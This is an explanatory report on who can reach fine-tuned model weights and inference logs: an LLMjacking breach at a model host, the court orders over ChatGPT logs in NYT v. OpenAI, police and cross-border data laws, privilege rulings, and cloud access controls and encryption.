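Fireworks attributes the attack to a financially motivated group that practises "LLMjacking", the theft of access to large language models for resale. The thief obtains a company's key, connects it to an unofficial service and sells requests cheaply to people who may not know where the access comes from. The key's owner gets the bill. If thieves sell $100,000 worth of a model's answers at a tenth of the normal price, they earn $10,000 and the victim owes $100,000.

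Sums of this size are realistic. Greig cites research by Google's threat intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant, who found cases with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. Some organisations accumulated $1 million in charges before they cut off the thieves. The researchers also found that some groups specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others, who resell it.

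This motive explains the attackers' interest in keys better than their interest in everything else. Evaluation jobs and coding traces are good places to look for keys to AI services, and so are the developers' computers that the tampered extension tried to open. The attackers may also have wanted transcripts and datasets mainly to search them for more keys. Driver's licences don't help anyone run a language model, but criminals can sell them to identity thieves.

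The attribution comes from Fireworks, and Bot Mutiny says it could not be checked. The attribution matters to customers because a group that only resells access would have little use for someone's fine-tuned model. If Fireworks is wrong, or if the group passed on what it stole, the data and weights could have gone to a buyer who had a use for them.

### What is known about the weights

Confirmed thefts of private weights are rare, so the attackers' access to customers' weights at a commercial host is significant. Few details are public. Fireworks says the attackers accessed incomplete weights in a limited number of accounts, which does not establish that anyone copied them. Uber, Cursor and Notion describe losses of data, source code and credentials, so the weights probably belong to other customers, whom nobody has named. No sign has emerged that anyone has used or sold the weights.

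The word "incomplete" is unclear. It may refer to checkpoints from training jobs that had not finished, as 杨's report suggests by calling the weights unfinished, or the attackers may have obtained only parts of some files. The difference matters to an owner because a checkpoint is a whole model that can run, while part of a file may not load.

A checkpoint saved in the last few minutes of training is nearly as good as the finished adapter, and a thief could test it for memorised text in the same way. One saved in the first few minutes is worth little because the adapter has learned almost nothing by then.

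Part of a file can be useful too if the base model is open. If the thief had all but a quarter of the layers of the clinical firm's merged model, they could take the missing layers from the public base and continue training, though nobody can say in advance how well the result would work.

If the thief also has the dataset, the weights hardly matter. With all the clinical firm's examples and the open base model, the thief could cheaply train a close equivalent. Its weights would differ from the firm's, so the firm would lose its best evidence of copying. The thief would also have the patient notes and would not need to extract anything from the weights. Fireworks' update refers to parts of datasets, and a customer can't judge its loss without knowing which parts.

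## Can courts and governments obtain the data, and does storage location matter?

Courts and police can obtain the same kinds of records by ordering a host to hand over what it has. They can sometimes also order it to keep what it would otherwise delete. The largest dispute of this kind began in December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying its articles to train models. Several other publishers have brought similar claims. The publishers wanted OpenAI's logs to see how often ChatGPT repeated their articles to users.

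### The order to keep deleted chats

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*). Until then, OpenAI had normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. For the next four and a half months, it kept copies of deleted chats in a separate store, though users could no longer see them.

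OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the services covered by the order as ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and the API on ordinary terms. API customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were exempt because OpenAI had none of their text to preserve. ChatGPT Edu was also exempt, and at a hearing on 27 May Wang confirmed that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, where the customer's administrators decide how long to keep conversations. The publishers later complained that OpenAI had denied having "possession, custody, or control" of Enterprise logs, although they pass through its service.

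Whether OpenAI had to keep a clinic's patient notes therefore depended on the clinic's contract. Because of a lawsuit about newspaper articles, OpenAI had to keep notes sent on ordinary terms, but notes sent to the same model through the API with zero data retention (ZDR) were still discarded as usual.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October it said it was still storing some data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could open. It no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The location that mattered here was where a conversation came from, not where OpenAI stored it.

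### Twenty million chats

The publishers also wanted to read the logs. According to OpenAI, they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for a sample of 120 million, and accepted 20 million as a start. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) explains that the 20 million were a random selection of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, so they included none from business or API customers.

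OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample, offering instead to search it and give the publishers only the chats relevant to their claims. In a letter to Wang that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI argued that courts do not let people who sue Google dig through the emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. The comparison is partly fair, since most of the 20 million chats had nothing to do with newspapers. But a search would have let OpenAI decide what counted as a match, and calculating how often ChatGPT repeats articles requires also counting the chats in which it does not.

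Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs. On 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders as "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy claim than people whose calls the government records, because the users had given OpenAI their text voluntarily and OpenAI kept it in the normal course of business. The same reasoning would apply to almost any log a host keeps.

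The court allowed only the publishers' outside lawyers and their consultants to read the chats. OpenAI first removed personal details with an AI tool, which made 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per chat. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles. According to the publishers, OpenAI had gathered 78 million chats by June 2023 and removed personal details from them for its own tests. If a user later deleted one of these chats, the copy in the test set may have remained.

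In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of chats after the lawsuit began and kept deleting after the May order, and that they lost about 5% of their chosen sample as a result. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs for their articles, although it had already built tools to do so. No ruling on these allegations is known. In its timeline of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI says it complied with the order to hand over the chats. Free Speech Center at MTSU's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* quotes a promise, made in reply to the motion, to "continue defending our users’ privacy".

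The main question, whether OpenAI infringed copyright, is still open. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that in September the Times, OpenAI and Microsoft each gave the judge their arguments for deciding the case before a trial. The judge had not ruled by 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

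Hosts will probably face more demands like these. OpenAI says the Times's lawyers pointed to another AI company, which OpenAI identifies as Anthropic, that had agreed to hand over five million chats in an unrelated case. A host's customers can do little about such a demand, because they are not parties to the lawsuit and may learn of the demand only after the judge has ruled.

### Police demands and a law from 1986

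US police usually obtain stored messages under the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with early email and rented computers in mind. The Act covers electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. A chatbot fits these categories awkwardly because its user is not writing to another person.

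Riana Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the act covers chatbots anyway. The article, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, is based on a lecture of 31 March 2026. For more than 20 years, courts have treated what a browser sends to a website as an electronic communication, even though a computer receives it. They have also accepted that search queries and text typed into online forms can be the "contents" of a communication. On this reasoning, prompts and answers are contents too, and police need a warrant to get them. To obtain one, they have to persuade a judge that the records probably contain evidence of a crime.

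The act still allows police to get certain contents with a subpoena, which is easier to obtain than a warrant. Most large companies insist on a warrant because in 2010 a federal appeals court held, in *United States v. Warshak*, that the Constitution protects email. The act's rules for remote computing are written for providers that may not look at the contents for purposes other than storage and processing, so a customer who lets a router use its prompts in return for a discount might lose some of the act's protection.

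Fine-tuned weights are an even less familiar case. The act's rules for remote computing cover material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sent, which could describe an adapter that a host trained on a customer's examples. But the act protects communications, and a court might decide that a file of numbers is not one. Police could then ask for it as an ordinary business record.

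The known warrants weakly support Pfefferkorn's reading. In 2025 an agent at Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, got a warrant requiring OpenAI to provide one ChatGPT user's account. The investigators knew of a prompt and its answer but not who had written the prompt. The agent's application cited the Stored Communications Act, although Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email. The FBI also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. That warrant is sealed, so nobody outside the case can check which law it relied on.

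Companies' own policies differ. OpenAI says it gives police the contents of US users' chats only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy mentions "a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which leaves room for the company to accept less than a warrant.

The search for an unknown ChatGPT user also shows that OpenAI can find an account from a prompt. Police could therefore ask for everyone who had typed something similar. Suppose they want every account that asked about a particular poison in one week, and 400 people did. Even if one of them is the poisoner, the police would get the names and chats of 399 innocent people. Pfefferkorn compares this with geofence warrants, which demand data about every phone that was in an area at a given time. These grew to over a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States, until Google changed how it stored location data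 and could no longer answer them. Pfefferkorn doubted that any outcome in *Chatrie*, a Supreme Court case about geofence warrants, would settle the question for AI.

If the act covers chatbots, it should also limit what private litigants can get from a provider, since it has no exception for their subpoenas. OpenAI relied on the act in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, when it asked a US federal judge to keep the attacker's chats sealed. The judge refused and allowed only narrow redactions, according to *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026). That ruling concerned public access to evidence and did not decide whether police need a warrant.

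### Are chats with an AI privileged?

Some confidential communications cannot be used in court even when police have them. Attorney–client privilege protects what clients and lawyers tell each other to get or give legal advice. A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for a lawsuit.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York decided whether these rules cover conversations with a chatbot. Bradley Heppner, an executive, knew that prosecutors were investigating him for fraud. Without instruction from his lawyers, he used Claude to write roughly 31 documents about his possible defence, and he later shared their contents with the lawyers. FBI agents found the documents when they searched his home. The government did not need Anthropic's logs, so no retention policy at Anthropic would have kept the documents from the agents.

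Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, held that records of Heppner's conversations with Claude were not privileged, in part because Claude is not a lawyer. The conversations were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff thought the purpose of the conversations was perhaps a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude to prepare to talk to them. But they had not told him to use it, so the question was whether he meant to get legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude tells users that it can't give formal legal advice. Sharing the documents with his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. The work product doctrine did not apply because he had acted on his own.

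The ruling is narrower than some reports suggested. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rejects the claim that using AI automatically gives up privilege. Rakoff wrote that if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, Claude might have counted as the lawyer's agent. A business contract that forbids the host to train on prompts or disclose them would also weaken one of Rakoff's reasons for the ruling. The clinical firm's lawyer who asked about buying Harbour Notes therefore has a better argument than Heppner had, but it might still fail.

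A week earlier, in *Warner*, another federal court had protected AI material as work product. NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* compares the two decisions and argues that *Heppner* seems to get privilege right. State Bar of Wisconsin's *AI Work Product Protection for Unrepresented Individuals, Not for Lawyers* reads them together as protecting, at most, people who represent themselves. Someone with no lawyer does the lawyer's work personally, which helps explain the difference. But the difference also means that employees who ask a chatbot about a dispute before calling the legal department may be creating evidence the other side can use. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that a growing number of Americans have had private chats made public in this way.

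### Location, control and the law that applies

Many companies try to avoid foreign demands by choosing a host that offers data residency, a commitment to store or process data in a named country or region. This commitment doesn't determine who can open the files, so an engineer in Seattle with the right permissions can still copy one from Frankfurt in seconds. It also doesn't determine which country's courts can issue orders to that engineer's employer.

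Some of Microsoft's cheaper AI deployments store data in the region the customer chose but may process prompts in any region where the model runs. A customer who wants to keep the nurse's request in Germany therefore has to choose both regional storage and a regional deployment.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are stored inside or outside the United States. In 2013, US investigators had demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and Microsoft argued that a US warrant could not reach them. Congress passed the act while that case was before the Supreme Court.

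A company has possession of a file that is on its own machines, and custody of one that it looks after for somebody else. Control is broader, and US courts differ on how to test for it. Some ask whether the company has a legal right to get the file, while others ask only whether it could get it in practice. A parent company that owns all of a German subsidiary and runs its computer systems would probably have control under either test.

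Under the CLOUD Act, to obtain data stored on foreign servers, US officials need a warrant or another order that US law requires, and the provider can challenge the order. The act does not require a provider to decrypt data it has no key for. Foreign companies can also be subject to the act if they do enough business in the United States.

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies target foreigners outside the United States and require American providers to help. A special court approves the general rules each year but not the individual targets. Congress renews the power every few years, and the 2024 renewal widened the range of companies that can receive such orders. The law allows the agencies to target a French clinic's staff if the agencies expect to obtain foreign intelligence, but they are unlikely to expect it from summaries of patient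 notes.

Chinese law also applies more to companies than to locations. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police or security agencies need data, after an official approval process. It also forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without permission. Lawyers disagree about how far these duties extend to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. When hosts forwarded requests to MiniMax, the company received the text, so choosing an American or European host did not keep the text out of reach of Chinese law.

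The EU tries to block some of these demands. Its data protection law, the GDPR, restricts sending personal data outside the European Economic Area, but it allows transfers to American companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, because of US surveillance. The current framework survived a first challenge in September 2025, and the French politician who brought the case has appealed.

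Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order to transfer personal data is recognised only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, although the transfer may be lawful on other grounds. Since 12 September 2025, the Data Act has required cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU where that would break European law. Providers must also publish which country's law governs their infrastructure, so customers can easily check this first.

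An adapter could fall under either law. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If ordinary prompts can extract patients' phone numbers from an adapter, a company should treat copying the adapter to another continent as a transfer of those patients' data.

### A French firm's adapter in Frankfurt

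Suppose a French company sells a summariser to hospitals in Lyon and keeps its adapter and 30 days of logs on machines in Frankfurt. A US prosecutor is investigating one of the company's customers for fraud and wants the adapter and the logs.

If a US-owned host runs the machines, the prosecutor can get a US warrant and serve it on the parent company in the United States. The parent probably controls the files and has to produce them or challenge the warrant. The judge can also forbid the host to tell the French firm. If the host complies without a basis in European law, it risks a GDPR fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, but if it refuses, a US judge can hold it in contempt. The CLOUD Act gives providers a special procedure for such conflicts only where the other country has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. No such agreement applies in this case,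 so the host would have to rely on the courts' general duty to respect other countries' laws.

If the host is a European company with no business in the United States, the prosecutor can't serve it there. The prosecutor usually asks the French or German authorities for help under a treaty, which can take months, and a European judge can refuse. The firm gains protection by choosing such a host, but it has to check who owns the host, whether the host has American subsidiaries, and whose machines it rents. If a European host keeps its customers' checkpoints in an American cloud, the prosecutor can serve the American cloud provider instead.

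A European host that owns a subsidiary abroad can also face orders for data from the subsidiary's country. In 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order requiring the French company OVHcloud to give Canadian police data about accounts on servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud objected that French law allowed it to hand over the data only through treaty channels, and it challenged the ruling.

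European police can also obtain logs held by a European host. German officers, for example, can seize logs in Frankfurt with the proper order. Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has also let authorities in one member state send orders directly to a provider in another. The provider normally has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency, wherever it stores the data. The US CLOUD Act also applies regardless of storage location, a principle many Europeans dislike, but under the EU regulation European courts are in charge.

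If the firm goes back to the US-owned host but keeps the encryption key on its own premises, a warrant for old logs or a backup of the adapter would yield encrypted files that the host cannot read. The prosecutor would then have to ask the firm for the key, through the French authorities. But while the adapter is running, an ordinary host has readable weights and requests in memory, and its engineers could in principle copy them.

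| Host in Frankfurt | How the US prosecutor proceeds | What the prosecutor can get |
|---|---|---|
| US-owned | Warrant served on the parent | Readable adapter and logs, unless a court upholds the host's challenge |
| European, with no US business | Request to French or German authorities | Whatever those authorities approve |
| US-owned, with the key held by the firm | Warrant served on the parent | Scrambled stored files, and possibly readable data from the running service |

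The European Data Protection Board made the same distinction in 2021, in advice on transfers to countries with intrusive surveillance laws. It accepted encryption as effective protection for stored data if the European customer alone has the key. Inference, however, is a cloud service that needs to read the data to process it, and the Board could not think of any technical measure that would be enough for such services.

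### Microsoft's answer to the French Senate

On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. A senator asked him to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but added that this had never happened and that Microsoft examines each demand and contests those it considers unfounded.

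Any American provider would have had to give this answer, because it follows directly from the law, though critics treated it as a confession. Providers reply that such demands are rare. AWS says that since it began publishing the relevant figures in 2020, it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States in response to a request. This is good evidence that, for a hospital, an ordinary criminal warrant is a small risk, probably smaller than a stolen key.

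The figures are less informative about intelligence requests, because US law lets companies report national security orders only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499, and often forbids them to tell the customer. Future governments may also use their powers differently from past ones. A company that would be seriously harmed by even one disclosure, such as a defence supplier, has reason to consider what the law permits as well as how often officials have used their powers.

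### Sovereign clouds

Cloud companies sell "sovereign" services to customers who worry that foreign governments could obtain their data, but the word has no single legal meaning. In January 2026, AWS opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, where staff in the EU operate separate systems. This makes it harder for an employee in the United States to copy a file. But Amazon still owns the service, and an American court could order it to use whatever control it has to obtain the data.

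France has a stricter standard, called SecNumCloud. A qualified provider must have its headquarters in the EU. A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold at most 24% of the provider, and all such shareholders together at most 39%. The rules allow foreign technology. S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, qualified in December 2025 with a service built on Google's software. Google does not run the service, which reduces its control over the data, but the customer still depends on Google for the software and its updates.

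The French rules matter most to public bodies, which a 2024 law requires to use such protection for especially sensitive data. A company that hosts patients' records needs a separate French certificate for health data. Its latest version requires the host to store the data in the European Economic Area and disclose any access from outside it. The host does not have to be European, so an American company could still store the summariser's logs in Frankfurt.

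EU governments have argued for years about whether a common cloud security certificate should include ownership rules like France's, and drafts in 2024 left them out. In October 2025 the European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for its own purchases, which grades services on eight objectives, including exposure to foreign law. The planned Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to set common rules for public buyers, is not yet law. Private companies can therefore still choose almost any host if they follow the GDPR and the rules for their industry.

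### Laws against moving weights abroad

No general law in the EU or the United States stops a company from sending its fine-tuned weights to another country. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule. The rule would not have covered the clinical firm's model. Training an open model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold, and fine-tuning adds almost nothing.

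Narrower restrictions can still apply. Sanctions forbid many dealings with particular countries, companies and people. China requires permission to export certain technologies, including some algorithms for personalised recommendations. Military software falls under arms export laws, whether or not it contains a neural network.

The data a model has memorised can matter more than its size. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted access by China, Russia and four other countries to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. For health data, the threshold is more than 10,000 people, which a firm with 30,000 patient notes could easily exceed. One of the rule's examples is a company that sells access to a chatbot that can reproduce the health data it was trained on. Under that reasoning, an adapter that can reproduce the patient notes it was trained on is subject to the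 same limits as the notes.

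## Which access controls change who can read weights and logs?

A host can hand over only the data it can obtain, and a thief with a stolen key can take only what that key opens. Customers partly control these limits by setting permissions, choosing who holds the encryption keys and deciding what to store.

### Five identities in one deployment

Clouds give an identity to every person and program that uses them. When a program tries to open a file, the cloud checks its identity against a policy, which is a set of rules on who may do what with which files. Security engineers recommend giving each identity only the permissions its work requires, a practice called least privilege.

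Suppose the clinical firm rents cloud machines, trains its adapter on them and then uses it to summarise notes. Five identities take part.

| Identity | What it needs | What it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Training job | Read the 30,000 patient notes and write a new adapter | Access to the request log or the adapter in use |
| Serving process | Read one finished adapter and add records to the log | Permission to change the adapter or read the log |
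| Developer | Send requests to a test model trained on invented notes | Access to the live adapter, real notes or the log |
| Support engineer | Open the one trace a clinic complained about, for an hour | Permission to search or export the log |
| Log-analysis tool | Read times, token counts and error codes | Access to the text of requests or to any weights |

AWS warns customers that a fine-tuned model can repeat its training data in its answers, so the developer's test model needs invented notes.

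A company that fine-tunes a model on AWS's Bedrock can separate training from use in a similar way. In AWS's sample rules for an encryption key, the identity that trains the model can create new keys for files and decrypt them, while the identity that uses the model can only decrypt. AWS also recommends a condition that limits the key to use through Bedrock. With that condition, someone who stole the credentials for using the model could send it requests but could not use the key directly to decrypt files.

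AWS's sample policy for request logs lets Bedrock add files to the log storage but not read them. An attacker who misused this permission could add false records but not read earlier requests.

Microsoft applies similar limits to its own staff. Employees who check for misuse need a team manager's approval for access, and they then look up individual requests by number from specially secured computers. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, these employees work there. If the clinical firm copied this arrangement, a thief with the support engineer's login might get one trace instead of a month's 210,000 records.

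A single service account with broad access undoes all this separation. Suppose the firm runs its training job, serving process and log-analysis tool under the same account, and an attacker exploits a flaw in the tool. The attacker would get only times and token counts if the tool had its own account, but the shared account also gives access to the patient notes, the adapter and the text of every logged request. The access records show only the shared account's name, so the firm can't easily tell a thief copying the adapter from the serving process loading it. The firm also can't disable the account without cutting off service to its clinics.

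Some permissions let an identity gain access it wasn't directly given. An identity that can edit the access policy can give itself any other permission. An identity that can start a job under another account can use everything that account can open, as Unit 42 showed on Google's Vertex AI.

Permission to change weights needs the same care as permission to read them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) warns that wrong storage permissions could let a malicious insider alter a model without anyone noticing. It recommends signing each checkpoint so that software can detect a changed file before using it, though a signature doesn't prevent copying.

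### Where the large clouds keep fine-tunes and logs

On a managed service, the host also stores files that the customer's policies don't cover. According to AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*, the customer's training data and test results stay in the customer's storage, but the fine-tuned model goes into a bucket that AWS controls.

*Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) describes a similar arrangement at Google. Google kept each customer's adapters in a separate bucket in a Google-run project, then loaded the adapter and passed it to the base model with each request. Google's employees needed a business reason to enter that project, such as helping to fix a fault, and Google recorded their access.

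Microsoft keeps uploaded training data and stored conversations in the customer's own Foundry resource, and the customer can delete them at any time.

The three companies have different rules for request logs, and those rules can depend as much on the model a customer chooses as on the cloud. The table draws on their product documentation and two pages on misuse, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

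| Cloud | Log for the customer | Log for detecting misuse | Who else may read the misuse log |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Off by default; goes to the customer's storage | Flagged requests to most OpenAI models and all requests to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days | AWS staff, for flagged Fable requests |
| Google | Off by default; goes to the customer's database | Suspicious prompts to most Google models, for up to 90 days; all requests to "Advanced AI" models, such as Claude Fable and GPT Astra, for up to 30 days | Google staff, for flagged prompts; Anthropic, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
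| Microsoft | Some features store conversations in the customer's resource | Samples of requests that suggest misuse | Authorised Microsoft staff |

Contracts change some of these entries. Google exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from the 90-day log, and all three companies can exempt some approved customers from having data stored for misuse checks. AWS describes Bedrock as having "zero operator access" but makes an exception for misuse checks. Its page on data retention allows staff to review any Fable request, while its page on misuse mentions only flagged ones. A hospital should ask AWS which rule applies.

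These rules can change within months. In June 2026, customers using Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS now calls that setting a legacy option and says it shares nothing with model makers. Google still requires customers to share Fable 5 requests with Anthropic, so who can read them can depend on which cloud the customer uses.

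A company can stop its staff from accepting such terms without approval. On Google's service, only people with a particular permission can accept the "Advanced AI" terms for a project, so an administrator can withhold it. AWS offers a sample policy that prevents anyone in an organisation from choosing a retention setting other than "none". AWS says this ensures that Bedrock never retains requests, but its documentation suggests that requests could still be retained in a region that nobody has configured, because that region uses each model's default, which may include retention. The setting applies to one region at a time, so the company should also set "none" in every region it uses.

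Customers who turn on logging can record more than they intend. Google Cloud says its logging for fine-tuned models covers every model behind the same network address. A developer who turns it on to debug a test model may also record real patients' notes if the live model shares that address.

### Envelope encryption, step by step

Clouds usually encrypt large files with two keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key encrypts the data key. The arrangement is called envelope encryption. For the clinical firm's adapter, it could work like this:

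1. The training job requests a data key from the cloud's key service. The service returns a readable copy and a copy encrypted with the master key.
2. The job encrypts the adapter with the readable copy and then erases that copy. It stores the encrypted copy next to the adapter.
3. When the serving process starts, it fetches both files and sends the encrypted data key to the key service.
4. The key service checks whether the serving process has permission to decrypt, records the request and returns a readable data key.
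5. The serving process uses this key to decrypt the adapter and loads it into memory.

The key service handles only the data key, which is 32 bytes for AES-256, so a 16 GB merged model never has to pass through it. The master key normally stays inside the service. AWS says its key service does not store or track data keys, so the program that receives a data key has to protect it.

With envelope encryption, a thief may need two permissions, one to read the file and another to use the master key. If the firm accidentally makes its storage public, a stranger who downloads the encrypted adapter can't run it. This protection is lost if the storage service automatically decrypts files for everyone allowed to download them.

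### Who holds the master key

| Arrangement | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| The host manages the key | Someone reading a stolen disk | Anyone who can use the host's service to decrypt the file |
| The customer manages a key in the host's key service | Someone who can reach the file but has no permission to use the key; future decryption, once the customer withdraws access | The host's service decrypting the file while it has access |
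| The customer holds the key outside the cloud | Any new use of the key that the customer refuses | The host keeping a readable copy from an earlier use |

With a customer-managed key, the customer can see when Bedrock uses the key. These records may not show every inference request, because a serving process that decrypts the adapter once can then answer thousands of requests without using the key again.

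Customer-managed keys also don't encrypt all stored data. Google does not use them for its misuse logs. Google Cloud says it doesn't use them for one kind of cache either, which stores data computed from prompts for up to 24 hours and is on by default for some Gemini models. If a clinic withdrew its key, the logs and the cache would still be readable. The clinic can switch off the cache, but may need Google's approval to opt out of misuse logging.

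AWS lets customers keep master keys on their own equipment. According to AWS, its key service can't view or delete these keys and can reach them only through a proxy, a program that the customer provides. Each request to the proxy includes the identity that asked for decryption, so the customer can allow some requests and refuse others. AWS calls the proxy "a kill switch" because turning it off stops all new encryption and decryption with those keys. But if the proxy fails, the customer's model might be unable to restart, for example during a hospital's night shift.

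External keys give little protection against a dishonest host. *AWS KMS XKS SoftHSM* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, points out that the host can read a file whenever it decrypts it, and could keep a copy. A government could then order the host to hand it over. There is no evidence that AWS keeps such copies, but the customer has to trust it not to. The host never needs to read backups and old datasets, so a customer can avoid this risk for them by encrypting them before upload.

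### Why revoking a key can come too late

A program that has already decrypted a file no longer needs the master key. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk attached to a rented machine. When the machine connects to the disk, it obtains the data key and keeps it in special hardware. If the customer then disables the master key, the machine can still read and write to the disk, and AWS notes that a machine can run for months or years without using the master key. Once someone disconnects the disk, the hardware erases the data key, and the next attempt to connect fails.

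Similarly, disabling a key doesn't stop a model that is already in memory. Suppose the firm's serving process loads the adapter at 9:00, an intruder copies it from memory at 10:00, and the firm disables the key at 11:00. The process can still answer requests until it restarts, after which it can't load the adapter again. To stop the model at 11:00, the firm also has to shut down the process. The intruder's copy keeps working either way because it is no longer encrypted.

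Disabling the master key after a theft prevents the thief from decrypting the adapter if they copied only the encrypted adapter and the encrypted data key. A thief who also obtained the readable data key can still decrypt it. The firm can encrypt its next adapter with a new data key, but that won't protect the stolen one.

AWS advises customers to disable a key before deciding whether to delete it, because disabling is easy to reverse and deletion is permanent. Deleting a master key can help a company get rid of data, since every copy that depends on the key becomes unreadable, including forgotten backups. Readable copies and exported datasets survive, however, and a mistaken deletion could destroy the company's only copy of its adapter.

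### The customer's own bucket and short-lived credentials

Fireworks' customers can keep a training dataset in their own bucket, and they can manage the encryption key for the data that Fireworks stores. With their own bucket, they can withdraw Fireworks' access to the dataset when training ends, but the checkpoints that stay with Fireworks may contain memorised parts of the data. To control both, a customer needs its own bucket for the dataset and its own key for the checkpoints.

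Fireworks also offers a Training API that stores no dataset. The customer's computer converts the text into tokens and sends them in batches, which Fireworks processes and discards. But Fireworks still receives the content, because anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn the tokens back into text.

Uber owned its bucket, but an intruder got in with working credentials. Replacing a key that works for a year with a token that expires after an hour cuts the time a thief has to use it from up to a year to at most an hour. Fireworks says it now connects to customers' storage and keys with short-lived tokens. Each token names the customer's account, so the customer's cloud can reject a token issued for anyone else. One exception is Google's cloud, where customers who store data grant access directly to Fireworks' service accounts.

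A one-hour token stolen before Fireworks discovered the misuse would probably have expired by the time the thief took Uber's data the next day. But an intruder who controls the system that requests tokens can keep getting new ones, so the host still has to remove the intruder.

### Private networks

A company can also make its keys work only from particular networks, as Cursor did after its breach. This does not stop an intruder who runs code on one of the host's machines, because those machines are inside a permitted network.

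Restrictions on outgoing connections help keep data from leaving a customer's cloud environment. Microsoft does not scan every model in its catalogue for flaws that could leak data, and it advises customers to run models inside a virtual network, a private section of the cloud with its own connection rules. On Google's cloud, a similar boundary blocks the sharing of request logs with model makers unless Google's support staff make an exception. Companies that want to use Fable 5 inside that boundary have to request an exception.

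### Keeping fewer logs and recording who reads them

Request logs need to be stored separately from the app's other files, because the people who fix the app seldom need to read the patients' notes in them. AWS's *Bedrock Settings*, a ready-made configuration, creates a separate bucket for logs with its own encryption key, and can also create a log with a set retention period. Permission to open the app's other files then doesn't give access to the logs.

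The firm should redact text before it stores a request. If it stores the original and redacts it overnight, a backup may copy the original first, and the redaction program needs permission to read everything. Redacting the firm's own log also doesn't change the copy that the host received.

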